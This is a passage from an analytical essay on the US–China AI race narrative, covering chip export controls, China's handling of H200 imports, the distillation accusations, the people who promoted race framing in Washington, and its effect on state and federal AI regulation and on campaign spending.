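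Given their timing, these measures were very likely replies, though officials must have prepared them in advance to act so quickly. In October 2025 the ministry copied the approach of the US foreign direct product rules, with new controls that covered some goods companies made abroad with Chinese materials or technology.

China's mineral controls were not always a response to chip controls. Those it imposed in April 2025 were a response to tariffs, which had little to do with AI. After Trump and Xi met at the end of October 2025, the two governments suspended their most recent restrictions for a year, so both were evidently willing to bargain with them. Mineral controls can hurt American industry, but they do nothing to speed up Chinese AI. They are better evidence of a security dilemma over supply chains, mixed with a trade war, than of a race to build AI.

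*The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese retaliation as a snowball effect, in which a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly even around Taiwan. The mineral controls fit the prediction that China would look for leverage elsewhere. The suspension of late 2025 shows that the two governments could also halt the escalation, at least for a while.

### Older plans and newer fears

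Support for Chinese chipmakers speeds up AI development more directly, but it began well before the US controls. The state set up its main semiconductor fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. It added a second fund of about 204 billion yuan in 2019, after the United States had cut off the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei from important suppliers. It added a third of 344 billion yuan in May 2024, seven months after Washington tightened the rules to cover the A800 and H800 chips. China therefore set the goal of self-reliance itself, though American pressure probably helped to justify the larger sums. Announced sums are also an imperfect measure of effort. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding found that the first fund had invested little by 2018.

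China's reasons for limiting travel are less clear. In early 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. According to *The three main doctrines*, the authorities feared that Americans might press the travellers for confidential information or detain them as bargaining chips. The second fear had a precedent, since Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief at America's request in 2018. The advice came soon after DeepSeek's R1 model had impressed the world, when Chinese companies had more secrets worth protecting, and was not a response to any particular American measure. It also made it harder for Chinese and American researchers, including those who work on safety, to meet.

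### The chips that China kept out

In December 2025, Washington agreed to allow sales of the H200 chip to China. According to All About Industries' *H200 in China*, Reuters reported on 14 January 2026 that Chinese customs had told border officials not to let the chips in. Officials also called technology executives to meetings and advised them not to buy any unless absolutely necessary. Chinese companies had nothing as good, so a government in a hurry to build AGI would presumably have welcomed the chips.

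Beijing soon partly relented and allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, according to Reuters' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports, sources say*. But few sales followed. On 24 February an American official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* adds that some buyers had pulled back even though each could have bought up to 75,000 chips. In July another official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

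Deliveries began that summer. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, but The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* says Beijing wanted them kept in Hong Kong. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong by early November (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). That is nearly 300 times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3.

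The estimate of 600,000 stockpiled chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company's licensed sales to China in the quarter to late October were $2.4 billion, which would come to only $4,000 per chip. A year earlier, an eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in China, or more than $30,000 per chip. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the chips as sold, or the estimate may be too high. Even a much smaller stockpile would mean that China was turning away compute its companies badly wanted. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for the same server, about three times the price a year earlier.

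China appears to have kept the H200 out mainly because the US export controls had made it fear dependence on American chips. Washington could cut off the H200 as abruptly as it had the H20. Keeping the chips out also guaranteed customers for Chinese chipmakers, which supported a plan for domestic chipmaking that predated the controls.

This suggests that Beijing put long-term self-reliance ahead of the fastest possible progress in AI. That would be an odd choice for a government that expected AGI to be decisive within a few years. But in July 2026, The Information reported, according to AsiaOne, that officials might let companies buy fewer than 200,000 H200s in total for training models, though they wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for running them. Training the best models requires the best chips, so this exception suggests that officials did care about keeping up with American developers.

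Chinese companies were less patient than their government. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. Smaller numbers of H200s reached the mainland through intermediaries. Chinese companies would almost certainly have imported far more American chips if the decision had been theirs alone.

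### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026 the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying the abilities of American models through distillation. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies had sent millions of requests to models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini since at least late 2024. Some companies hid their identities by using resellers known as "transfer stations", or shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They also tried to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model.

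The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique, but said these companies had broken American developers' terms of use and evaded their regional restrictions. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and wrote that it was "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker charge than government direction. In "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals..." (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

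China replied on 9 September. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and said distillation was a common practice by which models learn from one another. The spokesperson said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and that Washington wanted to protect a monopoly in computing power. The spokesperson also said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry did not address the alleged use of resellers to get around restrictions.

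The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said she had not read the reports, credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, and called for the two countries to work together, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry also said the two presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI.

Each government could see the other's conduct as aggressive and its own as fair. In the American agencies' view, Chinese companies were taking the results of very expensive research and threatening America's technological leadership. The Chinese ministry thought the United States, which already restricted chips, was now trying to restrict learning as well. If the agencies are right that distillation is central to Chinese AI, that also weakens the case that China is about to win, because a company that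 learns mainly from its rivals' models will find it hard to get ahead of them.

### How the race looks from China

Chinese officials and scholars usually reject the language of a race, at least in English. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that this language hides how much the two countries' researchers and companies still depend on each other and puts speed ahead of safety. Race talk also encourages officials to see even a precaution as an attack. Xiao is particularly worried about accidents. In a crisis, one side could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate strike, and fast-moving systems would leave little time to check.

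This is close to what Jervis wrote about the security dilemma, but it also suits Beijing, which presents itself as the cooperative party. The commerce ministry's complaints about American "hegemony" also express rivalry, and Chinese scholars writing for foreigners may say different things from military officers writing for each other. The 140 articles on military AI showed a plain fear of falling behind.

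American race talk has nevertheless affected Chinese debates. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its plan for "Winning the Race". She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line about global dominance had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

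## Who promoted the race framing in the United States?

China's government has shown few signs of racing to build AGI, but many officials in Washington came to believe it was racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh partly blames identifiable people in the United States for this belief. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he wrote that many prominent promoters of the race stood to gain from it "through investments, permissive regulatory changes, and other forms of influence".

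He developed the charge in *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper he wrote with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. They describe people in the technology industry as "power brokers" who used race framing to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu, a journalist, set out much of the case in her Transformer article on how Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race. She compares what people said about China with what they were asking for, the contracts and investments they held, and the policies that followed. She focuses on defence suppliers, researchers and officials who worried about AGI, and AI companies' leaders and investors.

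Liu and Hashim share a funder with some of those they describe. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving. Liu disclosed that the foundation funds both Transformer and the journalism centre where she works. It also funded CSET and the think tank RAND, which both influenced chip policy, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025.

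The article criticises organisations the foundation supported. But its headline blames Silicon Valley, and the people who designed the most important policy in the story came mainly from a university research centre and a government commission.

### Defence suppliers and the Schmidt commission

Liu begins with China's 2017 AI plan, which American defence circles noticed immediately. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS wrote that the United States stood "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". They expected the contest over AI to matter at least as much as the space race.

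Two younger companies, Palantir and Scale AI, pressed the Pentagon to spend more. Palantir sells data analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, and Alex Karp, who runs it, argued that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. This could only have been true of government spending, because American companies were spending far more than Chinese ones.

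Both companies stood to gain directly from a larger military budget for AI. Scale won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. This fits the charge that the lobbying worked, although $1.8 billion is a tiny part of a defense budget of more than $800 billion. The Pentagon also wanted the technology for its own reasons. In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper asked technology companies to work with the military on AI, and he too cited China's ambitions.

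The National Security Commission on AI had more influence than any single supplier. Congress created it in 2018 to study how AI could strengthen national security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was its chairman, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In March 2021 the commissioners delivered a report of about 750 pages, in which they wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". They asked for:

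- more federal money for AI research;
- a five-fold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI;
- closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers;
- tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

Commercial suppliers, including some of the commissioners' employers, could expect to profit from new research money and defence contracts. Export controls are harder to explain by profit, because American equipment makers risked losing Chinese customers. According to The Wire China (2025), the three largest of those companies later hired a well-known lobbyist and sent many letters to Congress and federal agencies to limit the damage.

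The government followed the commission's advice unevenly. The Pentagon's AI request roughly doubled, far short of the five-fold rise the commission had recommended. The export controls of October 2022 went further than the commission's proposal on chipmaking equipment and also covered AI chips. By then, some people who had worked on the report were in a position to act on it.

### The people behind the 2022 rule

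The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, many of whom spoke anonymously, about where the chip controls came from. They described a small group who had proposed the policy from outside the government, then joined the government and carried it out.

Jason Matheny led CSET before he joined the Biden administration. He had earlier researched threats to humanity's survival at the Future of Humanity Institute, which published *Racing to the Precipice*. At CSET, Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan helped write reports that urged the United States and its allies to tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. "We realized we had a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain," recalled Chris McGuire, who was leading research at Schmidt's commission. The first Trump administration had shown which legal tools could close it when,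 in 2020, it used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei.

By 2021 all five had joined the Biden administration, mostly on the National Security Council and in the White House science office. They could now make their case to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and through him to the president. Several former officials called Chhabra a key architect of the rule because he won the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. A former Commerce official said that Chhabra's team took existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". A separate WIRED investigation, which Liu cites, pointed to much the same group. It traced the key work to people who had overlapped at CSET and the science office, and named Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan.

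These people had no chips or models to sell, but they stood to gain influence over policy, and they gained a great deal of it. They received instructions to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as Biden's transition, so somebody above them already wanted such a policy, and they did not have to persuade a reluctant White House. Biden told his team to keep the controls narrow and "use a scalpel", but to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China more broadly.

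Matheny's background and CSET's funding suggest that fear of a Chinese AGI played some part in the chip export controls, and Liu says such fears partly drove the policy. The published rule, however, cited weapons and surveillance to justify the controls. On timing, officials said they wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100 and while China still struggled to make its own chips. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China sent almost 200 aircraft into the island's air defence zone and fired missiles into the surrounding waters. A former official said this created an "enabling environment" for controls that were already well under way.

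Liu herself writes that key members of the administration became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT came out, the month after the rule. Concern about AGI therefore explains the later controls better than the first ones. According to TIME, some officials came to think that the first superpower to achieve AGI would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, which only underlined what they had been arguing for years.

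### From misuse to China

In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, traces the ideas behind the controls. He starts with compute governance, the idea that one can control AI development by controlling the hardware. Researchers worried about the safety of advanced AI took an early interest in it. Triolo credits some of the ideas to Bostrom's papers on openness in AI development. In 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark helped write a report that drew attention to compute. It covered malicious use of AI by anybody, including criminals and terrorists.

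By Triolo's account, that general worry became in 2021 and 2022 a worry that China, an authoritarian state, might misuse AI or reach AGI first. It then combined with a second idea, popular with Sullivan and with China's critics in Congress, that the United States should exploit "choke points" in supply chains. People who wanted to keep dangerous technology out of the wrong hands found allies in those who wanted to slow down a rival, and restricting chips served both aims. Triolo says former CSET staff in the White House and the Commerce Department heavily influenced Sullivan's thinking, which agrees with what officials told The Wire China.

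Triolo's dates are probably too late. CSET's researchers were writing about Chinese access to chips before 2021, and Schmidt's commission named China as its main concern in March of that year. The two ideas may have developed side by side from the start, with some people holding both. Triolo also complains that nobody consulted a broad enough group of experts on Chinese politics, supply chains and technology before acting. The evidence for this is mixed. Officials from several departments argued for months about the revised rule of 2023, and the Commerce Department failed to win support for letting Nvidia sell China a chip about as good as the A800. But those officials disagreed about how strict the controls should be, while Triolo objects to the controls as a whole. He points out that the companies building China's best models are civilian and, in his view, have few or no links to the army.

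Two days before Biden left office, Axios columnists Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen wrote in *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that every background conversation with his senior team "came back to China", and that the officials "basically said" nothing else mattered. The officials did mention ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but the columnists concluded that every move was meant to stop China from getting ahead in AI, and that this was why the administration had restricted chips and chipmaking tools.

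This is the most direct evidence that the race framing had become the working assumption of people in power, but it is two journalists' summary of conversations with unnamed officials. The word "basically" suggests that the most striking line is a paraphrase. Sullivan, who spoke on the record, wanted the United States to win but was less single-minded. He told the columnists that he was not "an AI doomer", though he worried about powerful weapons becoming widely available. He also urged Trump to work with Xi Jinping on a global framework for AI, as earlier governments had done for nuclear weapons.

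### Company leaders and investors

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that American companies were racing each other to AGI "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". The earliest example in Liu's account comes from the New Yorker, which reported that in 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of government money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Nobody has since produced good evidence that the Chinese project existed. The request seems to have failed, because OpenAI's billions came from Microsoft and other investors.

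By 2025 OpenAI had a more receptive audience in the Trump administration. Its comments for the administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data, among other things. The finished plan supported the first two. The administration also used competition with China to attract foreign investment. In June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that Trump believed other countries had to choose between American and Chinese AI, and wanted those that chose America to invest in its infrastructure, including OpenAI's Stargate data centres.

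Wang made the most direct public appeal. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." It linked to a letter about China's progress and a five-point plan. Wang's company, Scale, sold to the military and could hope to sell it more. Six months later, the White House put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its own plan and called for faster government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon. The advertisement can explain little of this, because Trump had already chosen Michael Kratsios, a former Scale managing director, as his science adviser, and companies with an interest in AI had direct access to the new administration.

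Dario Amodei's position changed more than anyone else's. In 2017, according to Triolo, he warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Seven years later, as chief executive of Anthropic, he proposed what he called an "entente" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and credited the idea to a draft from RAND. It works in stages:

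1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, develops AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
2. The coalition uses the resulting lead, which may be temporary, to gain military superiority. This is the stick.
3. It offers a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its strategy to promote democracy. This is the carrot, which Amodei compared to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s.
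4. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated until they do better by accepting the same bargain.

Liu summarises the bargain as a demand that authoritarian countries become liberal democracies. In the passage that Triolo quotes, adversaries would only have to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits", and Amodei presented the strategy as his "current guess". The difference would probably not reassure Beijing, because from there the first two stages look like a plan to weaken China and then confront it with a superior army, even if benefits followed.

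Anthropic could benefit from such a strategy, because controls on compute hold back its Chinese competitors. In July 2026, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that the US government was considering banning the most advanced Chinese models, which could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. American companies had been turning to Chinese models because they were cheaper and nearly as good. Amodei's essay came out after the controls of 2022 and 2023, so it cannot have caused them, but it came out three months before the Biden administration issued its diffusion rule. In March 2025, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep strict controls on chips.

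In June 2024, a few months before Amodei's essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would come to take AGI seriously, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and called for more than a trillion dollars' worth of computing and power infrastructure. He also argued for racing on safety grounds, because a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to make AI safe and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues point out that this requires the leading country to care about safety once it is ahead, and China to either accept the American terms or be unable to resist them.

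Shortly afterwards, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund with the same name as the essay. It reportedly came to manage more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund gains if governments and companies build what he called for. But someone who expected AGI soon would make the same investments, so the fund is as much evidence of sincerity as of self-interest.

Five months after the essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. The proposal strongly resembles Aschenbrenner's idea, but this does not prove that the commissioners took it from him. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who defended the proposal by pointing to Chinese progress, was an adviser to Palantir's Karp and later became an under secretary of state. Others with industry ties joined the Trump administration. David Sacks, Trump's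 first AI adviser, had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

### Sincere beliefs and commercial interests

A financial interest in a claim is a good reason to check it, but does not make the claim false or the speaker dishonest. Even critics of the race framing accept that many people believed it. Alvin Graylin, who argues in the Asia Society paper that Washington has misdiagnosed the race, writes that its strategy "reflects genuine strategic concerns". Liu also accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

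The evidence of sincere belief in the race framing is strongest for the officials behind the 2022 rule. They imposed large losses on some of America's most valuable companies and spent months resisting the complaints. Sullivan defended the policy even after leaving office. When Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, Sullivan told The New York Times that the decision was "nuts", according to Brookings. He may have been protecting his legacy, but he was no longer in government and no longer had to win support for a policy.

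Some company leaders also said things that were awkward for their own side. Less than two months after his "AI War" advertisement, Wang joined Schmidt and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks in warning about race logic. They wrote, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that fear of falling behind could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI, and they compared such a race to Russian roulette. In May 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said people had overhyped the Chinese company DeepSeek, although a company that profited from fear of China would have had good reason to play up the threat. Clark did have a policy to defend, because Anthropic supported export controls and he added that DeepSeek might narrow the gap if it had unlimited compute. That support also put Anthropic at odds with Amazon, one of its largest investors, which belongs to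 a trade association that opposed making the controls stricter.

Companies used the race framing to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted to deny China chips so that democracies would reach powerful AI first. Nvidia lobbied hard to keep selling chips to China and said that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks agreed with Nvidia and defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. The framing mainly made its users harder to ignore, whatever policy they favoured. Samm Sacks of New America, a critic of the framing, described this as an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

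That remark supports the case against the promoters, because it explains why so many people would talk about China regardless of what they wanted. It also counts against the idea that the promoters created the demand, since a lobbyist can only use China in this way if members of Congress are already worried about it.

Companies also could not control the consequences of the race argument. The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that by tying AI to national security, the race narrative encourages the government to review and even license American models, as well as keep out foreign ones. It criticises the leading AI firms for trying to use safety warnings alongside calls to beat China.

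### Would Washington have raced without them?

Elected politicians of both parties used the same language. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). The investor Marc Andreessen had used the phrase online shortly before, so the example shows how quickly the idea passed from Silicon Valley to Congress and how willing Congress was to accept it. The White House tried to play down the real Sputnik in 1957, whereas Schumer, a leader of the opposition, repeated the comparison and called the model a wake-up call.

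Biden said in his farewell address that month that "America — not China — must lead the world" in AI. Senators from both parties were already talking about beating China when Altman testified at a Senate hearing in May. The Republican Ted Cruz said there that America "has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects these remarks.

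*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed the academic and policy literature and found that securitisation largely drove the framing, as state actors and policy commentators came to see technologies with both civilian and military uses as vital to national security. In this account, companies are one of several groups promoting the framing, and governments have their own reasons to listen to them. This explanation is hard to separate from one centred on companies, because the same people move between companies, think tanks and government. Schmidt, for example, advised Google as a technology executive and also chaired a commission for Congress, a role close to that of a state actor.

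US–China relations had also worsened before most of these people had much power. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) describes them as "in free fall" when Biden took office in January 2021. The first Trump administration had restricted Huawei, blacklisted the leading Chinese chipmaker SMIC, and pressed the Netherlands to limit sales of ASML's best machines before Chhabra and his colleagues arrived and before ChatGPT made AGI a common topic in Washington. Some further restriction on Chinese chips was likely no matter who staffed the White House. According to Phenomenal World (2025), a political consensus had put national security ahead of selling key technology to rivals, but it was breaking down by October 2025.

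Another group of officials might have restricted only chipmaking equipment, or only sales to companies with known links to the Chinese army. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis told The Wire China that one of the biggest surprises was that the United States would not sell AI chips to China at all. The Commerce Department wanted a looser limit in 2023, and its secretary, Gina Raimondo, later called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand".

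Events after the Biden officials left suggest that they mattered more to the policy than to the framing. Under Trump, the National Security Council lost many of the specialists who had worked on the export controls, and within a year the government had agreed to allow sales of H20 and then H200 chips to China. Talk of a race increased over the same months.

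## Has the race framing weakened AI regulation?

Dafoe wrote in 2018 that competitors in a technology race have strong incentives to give up safety for a better chance of leading. If he was right, officials who believe in an AI race should be less willing to regulate AI. This prediction is hard to test, because companies resisted expensive rules long before they talked about China, and Congress often fails to pass laws on technology even when nobody mentions a foreign rival. Companies also compete with each other, so a developer that cuts back on safety may be worried about another American firm rather than a Chinese one.

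### The case that deregulation backfires

In August 2025 Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argued that race framing had become an argument against regulation in both countries. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he describes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month of extra speed does more for national security than any safety rule could. A government that believes this will try to win first and regulate later. Abiri leaves aside whether "arms race" is an accurate label and asks only whether deregulation makes a country safer. He thinks it could do so only if three things were true:

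- extra speed produces a lead that lasts;
- rules slow developers down enough to matter;
- being first adds more to a country's security than hasty deployment takes away.

His best evidence is about how long leads last. He cites Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which measured how far the best American model was ahead of the best Chinese one:

| Measure | Earlier gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|
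| Users' preferences (Chatbot Arena) | 9.3% (January 2024) | 1.7% (February 2025) |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 17.5 points (end of 2023) | 0.3 points (end of 2024) |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 24.3 points (end of 2023) | 1.6 points (end of 2024) |

The gap shrank even though, by Abiri's figures, the United States had about ten times as much AI compute as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. He attributes this to falling costs, openly published models, and researchers taking their knowledge to new jobs. The two exam-style tests probably overstate the change, since the best models were close to full marks by then.

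When leads are short, regulation does less to harm a country's position in the race. If followers can catch up within months, a country that loses some time to safety testing can catch up too. This would not hold if a lead of a few months eventually became decisive, as someone who expects AI to take over AI research could argue.

Abiri is less convincing on whether rules slow developers. He writes that companies find clear rules easier to work with than uncertain liability, and that environmental standards helped create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. Some rules may well cause little delay, but others are meant to make developers wait.

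He argues that deregulation also harms security, and sorts the dangers by when they might arrive, as Dario Amodei did in his 2023 testimony to Congress. In the near term, a country without disclosure rules and liability for AI is more exposed to hacking and propaganda. Within a few years, small groups could develop biological weapons that once required a state laboratory, unless governments screen DNA orders and test models. Later, countries that race to AGI may deploy systems they cannot control. One gap in this argument is that American rules would not bind Chinese developers, several of whom release models that anyone can download, so a terrorist who got no help from an American model might try one of those.

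### Facebook and California

The claim that regulation helps China predates the current AI boom. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of users. According to Transformer, he called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat". He warned that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". His prepared notes also included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

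Congress passed no general privacy law afterwards, but it had other reasons, since the parties disagreed for years over whether a federal law should override state laws and let individuals sue. Other authorities acted despite the warning. California passed a broad privacy law two months after the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, and Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a case under an Illinois law that covers facial recognition. Zuckerberg was defending an existing business against new rules, which looks more like ordinary lobbying than a response to a foreign rival.

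In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

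Newsom did not mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it singled out large, expensive models whether or not people used them for anything risky. Companies had also complained about the cost, and OpenAI had argued that the federal government should make such rules.

Newsom may not have given his real reasons for the veto. But exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Talk of an AI race had increased in the meantime, so it cannot easily explain why he rejected one bill and signed the other. SB 53 required less of companies, and Anthropic supported it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law in December 2025 after negotiating a weaker version. Bargaining over costs fits these decisions better than fear of China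 does.

### Washington against the states

The framing is easier to connect to decisions in Washington. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. Transformer reports that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump right because Biden's order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

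Sacks reasoned much as Dafoe had predicted, and the country lost a real safeguard. But Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order, so R1 at most helped justify the decision. His party had also attacked the order by saying it imposed left-wing ideas, an objection unrelated to China.

Two months later, OpenAI commented on the administration's AI Action Plan, asking for data centres and looser copyright rules. Abiri records that the company also complained that a "patchwork" of state laws risked "undermining America's leadership position". It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models. The finished plan discouraged state regulation, so both companies got some of what they wanted.

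Almost any national company would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, though, and the administration opposed regulation before OpenAI wrote to it. The companies would probably have made their request anyway, and competition with China was a persuasive reason to give for it. In the same round of comments, Anthropic and OpenAI also used the framing to ask for some oversight, in which federal agencies could assess powerful models for national security risks.

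In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill containing a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican governors had objected to losing their powers, and some senators wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on copying musicians' voices. The vote suggests that fear of China did not outweigh every other concern in Washington.

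That December, Trump tried again without Congress by signing an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order says American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win a race with adversaries. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage states from passing new ones.

### Campaign money

The companies and their investors also spent heavily on politics. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates). According to Transformer, it raised over $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta also launched two super PACs.

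Meta also funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran television and Facebook advertisements about a race with China. Senator Bernie Sanders later appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on regulation. The American Edge Project's chief executive, Doug Kelly, claimed that China was running a propaganda campaign against American data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Such accusations can make politicians wary of supporting regulation even if nobody has shown that the regulation is bad.

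Anthropic, an AI company, funded the other side, giving $20 million to Public First, a network that supports regulation. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that Public First and Leading the Future together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running for Congress. He lost in June, but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The contest was crowded and both sides spent money, so the effect of the advertisements is hard to isolate.

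The super PACs sometimes campaigned on partisan themes instead of AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The super PACs apparently thought that ordinary partisan slogans would help these candidates more than warnings about China.

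*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts AI and cryptocurrency funds together and finds that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But Republicans lost both houses of Congress that night, so many of these candidates would probably have lost whatever voters thought about AI.

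### Developers ask for limits

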